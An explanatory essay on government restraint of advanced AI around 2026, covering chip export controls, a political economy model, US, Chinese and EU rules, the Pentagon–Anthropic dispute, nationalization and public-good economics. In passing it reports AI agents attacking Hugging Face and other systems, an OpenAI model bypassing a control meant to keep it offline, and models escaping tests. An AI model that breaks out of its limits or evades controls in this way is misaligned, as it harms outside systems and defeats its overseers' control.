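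The bureau belongs to the Commerce Department, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. That fits the Treasury Secretary's complaint that Commerce had acted too slowly. Politics probably also affected the timing. A few days earlier, Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. His resignation heightened concern about Chinese access to Nvidia's chips through Southeast Asia, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026). Nvidia has since reinstated him. Commerce skipped the usual public comment period before the rule took effect, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

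Chip controls are costly for the country that imposes them. In 2025 Nvidia expected new restrictions to cut $8 billion from one quarter's sales. A government interested only in growth wouldn't give up those sales, so the controls are better evidence of concern about China than speeches about the AI race. The controls may encourage Chinese companies to develop their own chips and use computing power more efficiently, but AsiaOne reports that they have helped keep American companies ahead. The controls also affect Gulf governments, because the Emirates are among the countries that need US licences for advanced chips.

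China published its own draft list of export controls on 16 October 2026. It covers 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, and would ban some exports and require licences for others. The ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve defence or central government functions, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times. The commerce ministry calls the revision routine and says it targets no particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

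The draft has large exemptions. Chinese companies could still offer their models abroad through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and technology that is already public would be exempt. Low prices have won Chinese models many foreign users, and China would lose that advantage under strict limits. In July, Reuters reported that officials had discussed going further by restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models.

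Companies must register some overseas transfers while the list is still a draft. *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) cites an account linked to state television, which reported that by 22 October DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. Chinese officials now learn of such releases in advance, and final rules could let them stop some.

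## What makes a government restrain AI?

Rulers have sometimes turned down technologies that would have made their countries richer. In the first half of the nineteenth century, Russia's tsar and nobles opposed railways and factories, and Austria-Hungary's rulers came to fear that trains would spread revolution. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) argues that these rulers were protecting their power more than their income. Rulers who are sure of staying in office can tax a new industry and share in its profits, but those who lose office get nothing, because nobody can credibly promise to compensate them afterwards. The paper calls this the political replacement effect.

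### When rulers block a technology

In their model, a ruler decides whether to adopt a technology that multiplies the country's output by *α*, and citizens then decide whether to keep the ruler. Citizens like rulers who make them richer, which gives the ruler a reason to adopt it. But new technology also disrupts society, which makes the ruler easier to remove. Factories, for example, enriched a business class that wanted a share of power and brought discontented workers together in cities.

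Let *μ* stand for the ruler's advantage over challengers after adopting the technology. Blocking it preserves a larger advantage, *γμ*, where *γ* is greater than 1. The ruler's chance of staying in power is

- *½ + μ* after adopting
- *½ + γμ − (α − 1)* after blocking.

The term *α − 1* is the extra output citizens could get by replacing a ruler who blocks the technology with one who adopts it. Power is also worth *α* times as much with the technology, so the ruler blocks it only if *α(½ + μ) < ½ + γμ − (α − 1)*, with each chance of keeping power capped at 100%.

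In an invented example, the technology raises output by 10% (*α* = 1.1) and blocking it triples the ruler's advantage (*γ* = 3). The last two columns give the value of each choice as a multiple of the value of holding power without the technology.

| Ruler | *μ* | Chance of staying if adopting | Chance of staying if blocking | Value of adopting | Value of blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0 | 50% | 40% | 0.55 | 0.40 |
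| Strong but insecure | 0.35 | 85% | 100% | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Fully secure | 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 1.10 | 1.00 |

Only rulers who are strong but insecure block new technology. Weak rulers adopt it because citizens would otherwise replace them with someone who would, and secure rulers have nothing to fear from it. Rulers are also more likely to block it when office brings them large private rewards, such as income from land worked by serfs.

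The insecure ruler would adopt the technology if it raised output by 50% instead of 10%, because adopting would then be worth 1.28 and blocking still 1.00. A foreign enemy could also lead the ruler to adopt, even if the gain stayed at 10%. Suppose the enemy has a 50% chance of invading and removing the ruler if the country falls behind, but a 45% chance if it keeps up. Adopting is then worth 0.51 and blocking 0.50.

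Russia fits this quite well. Its elite accepted industrialisation after the country lost the Crimean War, and the unrest that followed in the cities led to the revolution of 1905. Britain's landowners, whose power was protected by the House of Lords, never seriously resisted factories. By 1860 Britain had eight times as much industry per person as Russia. Acemoglu and Robinson admit that their reading of these cases is speculative. A handful of countries can't prove the explanation right or wrong, because they differed in many other ways.

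### Does AI threaten rulers?

The model helps to explain why the leading governments aren't trying to block AI. They expect large gains, and the United States and China each see the other as a threat. AI may also make rulers more secure, as facial recognition did for Chinese local authorities in the study by Beraja and colleagues, and rulers have no reason to block a technology that strengthens them.

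AI could still enrich a rival group, the AI companies, but a government that fears them can try to control them without giving up their technology. Rulers can also adopt AI and suppress the parts that threaten them, a choice the model leaves out. For example, China's government can have the chatbots it wants, which write good code and don't criticise the Communist Party.

The model fits democracies less well, because citizens in the model always welcome the technology and many real voters don't. *美发布新版人工智能行政令* (王, 2026), an article in China's military press, cites polls in which about 70% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 51% were pessimistic about its long-term effects. When voters fear a technology, competition for office gives politicians a reason to restrain it. The model also leaves out the possibility that the technology could cause a disaster. Other pressures must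 therefore explain much of the restraint governments have adopted.

| Trigger | Case | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Security threat | Anthropic's Mythos model finds weaknesses in software | US executive order of June 2026 |
| Visible harm | AI agents break into outside computer systems | White House accord, EU inquiries |
| Danger to the rulers' control | Chatbots discuss politics with the Chinese public | Content rules and registration |
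| Public anger | Voters object to AI and data centres | Promises meant to reassure them |

### The American shift

The Trump administration spent 2025 removing rules on AI. Its order of 2 June 2026 was its first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release, according to *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray. The main worry was that models like Mythos could find and exploit weaknesses in the computer systems of hospitals, banks and utilities.

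*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House invited AI executives to the signing of an almost identical draft of the order in late May, then abruptly postponed the signing. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days to review a new model, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump settled on 30 days for the review, which is voluntary for companies, so industry won 60 of the 76 days in dispute.

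Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then let the government examine such a model before they share it with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The tests don't cover biological weapons or loss of control, so a model could be very dangerous in those ways and still fall outside the programme. Trump also added a clause to stop officials from using the order to require licences.

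The same month, Trump told national security agencies to adopt AI faster (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). The two policies are compatible, because a government that depends more on AI has more reason to find out what a new model can do, especially if it sees the model before anyone else.

In July, OpenAI's agents caused visible harm when they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own over the following weeks. These incidents did not immediately change Trump's public position. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026).

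Fifteen days later, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies should set up:

- internal controls that track what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment
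- an internal team that checks that these controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord has no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

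Some of the companies were already doing part of this. Leading developers had controls against cyberattacks before the summer, and OpenAI's model bypassed one meant to keep it off the internet (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began. An independent board committee could help by giving worried staff someone else to report to, and it would help more if people outside the company could find out when the board ignored staff warnings.

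The accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, so it could make AI safer without slowing anyone down, like the audits in Gan's race model. It also had a public-relations purpose. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said it was meant to assure Americans that the technology was trustworthy. At the same event, Trump said that communities should oppose data centres only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor".

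Amodei described the accord as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility. On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*). A task force can coordinate agencies, but it can't order a company to delay a model unless existing law allows it. Trump has moved from removing rules to asking for cooperation, and his remarks in November, accepting "guardrails" but opposing "robust regulation", describe the policy fairly well.

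### China's rules on content

China's government has more direct control over what AI companies release. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator before offering the public a chatbot that could influence public opinion. A 2024 technical standard requires the model to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse. Since September 2025, services have also had to label AI-generated content.

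Registration gives Chinese officials a practical way to hold up a launch, which their American counterparts lack. But the 2023 rules don't apply to research or to models that a company keeps from the public, so a developer can train a far stronger model and use it for its own research without passing the assessment. Filtering takes staff and computing power, and the rules may delay a chatbot's launch by weeks or months, but they do little to limit how capable the next model is.

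The Party's controls on AI fit the political replacement effect, in a mild form. The Party restrains the uses of AI that could most easily weaken its hold on power, and leaves alone or subsidises most of the rest. Some of the controls could also make AI safer, because a company that has to test a model for banned political content could use similar methods to test whether it helps people build weapons. However, officials may not demand equally strict tests for such dangers.

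### The EU's new powers

Of the three, the European Union has the strongest legal powers over frontier models. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models, impose fines and order companies to fix problems, according to Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), a Chinese business news report. In September a Commission spokesman said it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

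The EU can fine an AI company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three per cent is about eleven days' revenue, which a frontier company might accept to stay ahead of its rivals. Losing access to the whole European market would be much worse.

The EU has postponed other parts of the Act. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Rules for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, which include some AI tools for hiring and education, were due on 2 August 2026 but will now apply from December 2027. Those for high-risk AI built into products such as machinery will apply from August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*. The delays mostly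 help businesses that use AI, and they don't exempt frontier companies from the rules on general-purpose models.

Staffing is a bigger weakness. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic alone is moving almost three times as many technical staff to safety and security. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. National regulators are also behind. By March, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their point of contact, a step due the previous August.

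The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, how they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed since, and whether newer models are harder to monitor.

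An open letter that Uuk summarises urges EU leaders to take stronger measures, up to fines and removal from the market, if the answers are unsatisfactory. Its signatories, who include the AI researcher Stuart Russell, also want the EU to verify what companies report about their computing power and test results. The strictest duties currently depend on the companies' own declarations.

It is also uncertain how early in development the EU can intervene. The summer's incidents happened during testing, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. If it doesn't, the EU could keep a dangerous model off the European market, but its developer in California could still use it to build a stronger one.

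The EU may find restraint easier than the United States does because most frontier companies are American. If the EU recalled a model, Europeans would lose the use of it, but companies elsewhere would lose most of the profits. These incentives don't make European fears insincere, but they suggest that the Commission will find it harder to act against a European company such as Mistral, whose interests already helped turn France against strict rules.

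### Talks between rivals

The Chinese and American governments could restrain AI more easily if each trusted the other to do the same. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

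Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement after the talks included that agreement. Neither government has therefore made a published commitment that the other could cite, and neither has promised to train weaker models or release them more slowly.

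The incident channel may still be valuable. If an American company's AI agents escaped and attacked a Chinese power grid, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate unless Washington could quickly explain what had happened. But a government that wants to hide how advanced its AI is will hesitate to report an incident that would reveal its capabilities, so the channel will probably work best for accidents that the other side would have noticed anyway.

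### What the Paris Call commits anyone to

On 9 November 2026, President Macron of France hosted a meeting of about 50 leaders, executives and researchers that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies as signers. A list dated the next day in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has nine countries, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed. Google, Meta and China did not, nor did the United States, though Bessent took part in the discussions.

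Developers' strongest promise is to build mechanisms to shut down their models, including during training and internal use, a stage of development that the AI Act may not cover. They also promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. But they promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", which could let a company continue as before.

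The governments that signed the declaration promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and agreed to share information about serious incidents. They agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help. They set no shared limit on risk, so nobody has defined when a developer would have to use its shutdown mechanism. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth.

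### How much of this slows AI development?

| Measure | What it asks for | Power to delay a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| US order, June 2026 | Up to 30 days' government access | Only if the company agrees |
| White House accord | Controls, audits and board oversight | None |
| Chinese rules | Assessment, registration and filtering | Can delay public launch in China |
| EU AI Act | Documents, risk management and incident reports | Can restrict or recall models in the EU |
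| US-China talks | Dialogue and incident reports | None |
| Paris Call | Disclosure and shutdown mechanisms | None without a company's consent |

Most of these measures add reporting and checks, and none limits the speed of development. The Chinese and European rules can delay a model's release, but companies can usually keep developing stronger models in the meantime. The EU could slow development indirectly, because a company that lost European sales would have less money for research, but the Commission has not yet recalled a model.

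Better reporting could make later limits possible, because rivals can more easily limit the pace of development if they can quickly detect when one of them speeds up. Reports of hacking incidents don't show how fast a company is moving, and the safety procedures that some US state laws require companies to disclose show little about it. Regular information about computing power and the models companies use internally would be a better indicator, so the open letter's request for verification matters more than another promise to share best practices.

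Governments have been much more willing to slow down other countries' AI than their own. US export controls apply to companies that never agreed to them, but the federal government has so far relied on consent when restraining American developers, even after their models attacked outside systems.

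## Would a government take AI companies into its own hands?

A government that can't order an AI company to change its plans could try to buy or seize it. Ownership brings a claim on profits and usually voting rights, while control is the power to decide what a company builds, when it releases its products and who may use them. A state can have one without the other. For example, it could hold 5% of a company's shares without votes and receive part of the profits, but it couldn't delay a model. It could also restrict a model through the right contract or security order without owning any shares.

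Nationalization ordinarily means that the state takes ownership. Soft nationalization means growing state control through contracts, rules and oversight, without ownership. The US government's options run from light to heavy:

| Step | US legal tool | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Purchasing terms | The company can refuse |
| Security rules | Export controls, clearances, bans on suppliers | Courts can overturn orders that exceed the law |
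| Compelled production | Defense Production Act | May not cover changes to a model |
| Minority stake | Purchase, gift, or shares in return for grants | Needs the company's consent, and perhaps Congress's |
| Majority stake | New law, such as a tax paid in shares | Votes in Congress, claims for compensation |
| Single state project | New law and compulsory purchase | Compensation, and staff who can leave |

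The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president make companies put defence orders first. Forcing a company to retrain its model would go much further. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier company, notes that it is unclear whether the government can compel companies to make new products, even ones as simple as masks or ventilators. A version of Claude without some of its safety training might well count as a new product.

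Outright seizure is harder still. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during a war without authority from Congress. Even if Congress gave that authority, the Constitution would require the government to pay the owners "just compensation", which normally means market value. Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion when it began trading, so taking over that company alone would cost nearly 30% of a year's federal tax revenue at that price.

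### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The military's terms allowed it to use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't see how the military used the model.

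In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address.

On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the military, the military's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats conflicted, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the government needed it.

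Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business. He also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, a contradiction the company raised in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

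The Pentagon probably went beyond cancelling its contract because the contract gave it little leverage. The contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, about what Anthropic now takes in every 26 hours. Losing customers who also sell to the military was a far bigger threat, and Anthropic told the court it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

Hegseth had labelled the company under two laws, so two courts heard the case, and they disagreed. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, set aside the first designation. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no fair chance to respond beforehand. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Pentagon officials had kept negotiating after the ban, telling Anthropic "we are very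 close here".

In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the second designation, which was made under a broader law from 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the majority thought the company might do this in ways that denied the military a function it needed. They also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the refused contract term rather than Anthropic's campaigning on AI safety.

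The same reasoning could apply to any AI developer, since they all shape their models in training. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

The second designation remains in force. In September the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will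 probably agree to rehear the case, because it has overturned rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

The Pentagon does have a reasonable argument. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) contends that armed forces can't base their plans on a vital supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of its product. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. But it isn't a reason to stop contractors from using Claude for non-military work. The wider ban makes more sense as a warning to other companies. Anthropic gave up the Pentagon's business rather than drop its two limits, but a smaller company might not be able to afford to do the same.

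### Proposals for public ownership

Trump had already made the government a shareholder in other industries. The Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* counts 30 announced investments worth $26.7 billion. In the largest, the government acquired 10% of Intel with grant money intended for chipmakers.

In June 2026 Trump said the government might also take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). He argued that the stakes would make Americans rich and help them like AI better (Hale, *'It would make 'em rich'*, 2026). They would also give him an answer to voters who dislike AI, and more influence over the companies.

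OpenAI reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of its shares. Altman wanted the other leading companies to do the same, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). Giving away shares puts a company at less of a disadvantage if every rival has to do it too. Anthropic did not take part.

Five per cent of Anthropic at its listing price is $75 billion, or about $220 for each American, so the public's gain would be modest. OpenAI might gain more than the public. Sebastian Mallaby, one of the podcast's hosts, suspects that Altman wants to show investors that the government is on his side and will steer contracts to him. After the Intel deal, the Commerce Secretary called technology executives and urged them to use Intel's chips. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that AI companies may want protection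 against regulation and Chinese competition.

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax of 50% on large AI companies, payable in shares. The government would get votes and board seats, so it would gain control as well as income. Half of Anthropic would be worth about $2,200 per American. Libertarian critics call the plan unconstitutional. If the courts agreed that it was a seizure of property rather than a tax, the government might have to pay for the shares, and the public would gain much less.

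None of these proposals appears to have given the government a stake in a frontier company by early December 2026. A House bill to renew the Defense Production Act would create a legal framework for such investments. The plaintiffs in a lawsuit over the Intel stake argue that the government can't become part-owner of a listed company without Congress's approval.

In August, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders made a different proposal in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. The government would take over the two companies only if they failed. Their research would move to national laboratories under congressional oversight, and local or regional utilities would run their data centres. Staff would earn civil-service pay.

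Taking over a failing company is more practical because its shares are cheap and its employees have less to lose. The US government did something similar after the 2008 financial crisis, when it owned about 60% of General Motors and 92% of the insurer AIG, and it sold both stakes within about five years. But three months after the essay appeared, investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. The proposal could become relevant again if AI shares crash.

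### Would public ownership make AI safer?

A single owner could end the race between American companies. In Gan's race model, a common rule on speed cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%, and a government that controlled all three labs could adopt that rule. A 5% stake without votes would not let it do so. As owner, the government could also guard model weights more closely and spend the profits on the public.

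But a state project might start a race with other countries. *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) describes a scenario in which the United States seizes control of AI development and other governments start their own programmes for fear of being left behind. The 6% in Gan's model also depends on an owner who wants to go slowly, and a president who wanted to beat China might run the project at full speed.

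Ownership also creates a conflict of interest for a government that regulates the same companies. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises this concern about OpenAI's offer. Suppose a safety rule prevents $100 billion of harm to the public but lowers the value of a $1.5 trillion company by 4%, or $60 billion. The rule is worth having, but it would cost a government with a 5% stake $3 billion, and one with a 50% stake $30 billion. Officials who watch the budget would see that loss immediately, but the harm they prevented would never appear in the accounts. Equal stakes in every company would give officials less reason to favour one over another, but officials could still regulate the whole industry too leniently.

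Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, see public shares as a way for people to influence how a handful of companies remake work and public debate. But if the president controls the shares, they would mainly give the president influence, and Wilkins and Tucker concede that Trump's deals have involved little or no public debate.

The most serious objection to nationalization may be that it concentrates power in the state. Anthropic could refuse to help with mass surveillance because it was a private company with other customers. The head of a state laboratory who refused would probably be fired. A leader with sole command of the strongest AI might also use it to stage a coup. Several readers of Schneier and Sanders's essay objected that they wouldn't trust the current administration with such laboratories, and one of them wouldn't trust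 any government.

A takeover could also drive away the people who make a laboratory valuable. The former employee's essay describes a hypothetical escalation in which the government forces a company to stop its model from refusing requests. A few senior safety researchers leave, work slows, investors lose confidence, and the government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind. Leading researchers can leave easily, since many are already rich and California doesn't enforce agreements that bar them from joining competitors. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Pentagon case, so resentment could spread to other companies.

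So far, Anthropic has fared better than this story suggests. Nine months after Trump's ban, it raised a record sum from investors. But the government had only stopped buying from Anthropic and tried to stop others from doing so, and hadn't forced anyone to build anything. The talent argument may also weaken as AI does more of the research, because a state laboratory would then need fewer people.

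### Why control is likelier than a takeover

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is probably a poor guide to what a government would do with AI companies, though it is a popular model for a takeover. Private companies already own the leading models, employ the researchers and serve the customers. Some AI laboratories are also hard to separate from the rest of a business. Google builds its models into its search engine and cloud services, so taking over its laboratory would disrupt both. Many American officials also believe that private competition is why the United States leads in AI.

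The main reason to doubt a takeover is that the US government can get most of what it wants without owning the companies. It wants early access to models, protection for their weights, military use, and a way to keep the technology from China. Contracts and security rules can provide these, and officials can add them one at a time as their fears grow. If the government borrowed $1.5 trillion at 4% to buy Anthropic, it would pay $60 billion a year in interest, though it would also own any profits. By comparison, its contract with the company had cost at most $100 million a year.

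The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that soft nationalization has already begun. One of its examples is Fable 5, a public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. In mid-2026, the US government ordered a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5 after learning of a possible way around its safeguards. The information reportedly came from Amazon, whose cloud business hosts AI models. Anthropic thought the problem was too limited to justify broad restrictions. Nobody had settled who had the authority to decide, and officials and companies seem to have improvised.

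A crisis could make a full takeover much more likely. The Cairo Review lists four possible triggers: a model with alarming new abilities, a major advance that officials learn about too late, military dependence on AI, and a Chinese breakthrough. If leaders believed that AI would decide a war or threaten human survival, Congress could change the law quickly, and they might consider $1.5 trillion a reasonable price. The legal obstacles are therefore a better guide to how the government will act when it is moderately worried than when it panics.

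### How China steers its companies

China's government could take over an AI company far more easily than the US government could, but it has less need to. It already influences companies through registration rules, data laws, security reviews, partnerships with state-owned firms and decisions about who gets computing power. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering". A Chinese company that disliked an order would have little hope of defeating its government in court, as Anthropic defeated the US government in California.

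The Communist Party also has economic reasons to leave AI companies in private hands. It wants AI used throughout the economy and relies on competing firms and ambitious engineers to develop the technology. A law passed in 2025 reaffirmed that private business is an important part of the economy. If officials took over a leading developer, its best researchers might leave and the rest might spend their time on reports to superiors, as the American essay predicts for a US company.

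When the US or China tightens control over its AI companies, it can also push the other to do the same. If American laboratories work closely with the Pentagon and spy agencies, Chinese officials have more reason to treat those laboratories as part of the US military effort and to tighten control over their own companies. The US National Security Agency has reportedly used Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, so that view of the laboratories would be plausible.

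## Is advanced AI a public good?

People who want governments to fund or own AI often call it a public good. Some mean that AI meets the economic definition, which is that one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be prevented from using it. Others mean that AI should serve and be available to everyone. Neither claim follows from the other. Everyone needs bread, but it isn't a public good in the economic sense, because two people can't eat the same slice. A published method for making a biological weapon does meet the economic definition, but few people would want everyone to have it.

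In a review of the economist Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, Anomaly (2009) warns against confusing what people collectively want with what a moral theory calls desirable. Barrett had suggested that international bans on therapeutic cloning could be public goods, although it was unclear how many people had any opinion on the subject. Similarly, someone who thinks AI should be free for all needs a moral argument, which the economic definition of a public good doesn't provide.

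### Rivalry, exclusion and free riding

A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if somebody can keep people from using it. Bread is both, so it is a private good. Street lighting is neither, which makes it a public good. A streamed film is a club good, because an extra viewer costs the company almost nothing but the company can require a subscription. Ocean fish are rival, but it is hard to keep boats away from them.

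Many goods fall between purely public and purely private, and where they fall can change. CORE Econ's *Public goods and bads, open access, and shared resources*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a road that becomes rival as traffic builds up. Copyright lets a publisher exclude people from a text that anyone could otherwise copy.

When people buy a private good, each compares the price with their own benefit. Everyone benefits from the same unit of a public good, so their benefits add up. The economist Paul Samuelson showed in 1954 that a society should keep providing more of it until

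*MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC*

where each *MB* is one person's benefit from one more unit and *MC* is what that unit costs. *Public Goods and Private Goods*, a set of lecture notes, derives this condition for two people choosing the size of a flat. Suppose another square metre is worth $6 a month to one of them and $5 to the other, and adds $10 to the rent. They should take the larger flat, although neither would pay for the extra space alone.

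The same reasoning applies to AI safety. Suppose ten countries each value a new safety method at $3 billion, and it costs $12 billion to develop. The method is worth $30 billion in total, so somebody should develop it. But a country that paid for it alone would lose $9 billion, so none would. If all ten shared the cost, each would pay $1.2 billion and gain $1.8 billion. But a country that let the other nine pay would gain the full $3 billion. Economists call this free riding. Any five of the countries could pay $2.4 billion each and still come out ahead, but each would rather be one of the five that pay nothing.

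Samuelson's condition also determines how many methods the countries should fund. Suppose each additional method costs the same but is worth $0.2 billion less to every country than the one before. The tenth is then worth $1.2 billion to each country, or $12 billion in total, which is what it costs. The countries should therefore fund ten methods, but without an agreement they would fund none.

### Which parts of AI are public goods?

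Advanced AI combines equipment, computer files, knowledge and effects on the rest of the world, so no single label fits all of it.

| Part of AI | Rival? | Excludable? | Type of good | What policy can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes | Yes | Private | Change who can buy or use them |
| Running a model | Yes, unless there is spare capacity | Yes | Private, or club with spare capacity | Subsidise access |
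| Closed weights | No | Yes | Club | Make them public by requiring release |
| Open weights | No | Not after release | Public | Restrict release beforehand |
| Published research | No | No | Public | Keep future research secret |
| Safety knowledge | No | Only while secret | Club, then public | Fund it or require disclosure |
| Protection from catastrophe | No | Mostly not | Public | Change how much there is |

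Copying a model's weights costs very little, but running the model uses chips and electricity that can't serve anyone else at that moment. A hospital might therefore download a large open model for free but be unable to afford the computers to run it. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University report (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), stresses that an open licence does little for people who lack the computing power, data and expertise to use a system.

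Closed models provide less value than they could because their owners have to charge for them. Suppose a company charges $20 a month for a model, and each additional customer costs it $5 a month to serve. Somebody who would pay at most $12 goes without, although serving them would create $7 of value a month. If the company cut the price to $5, it would reach that person but earn nothing towards training its next model. Free accounts with limited use reduce this problem but don't eliminate it.

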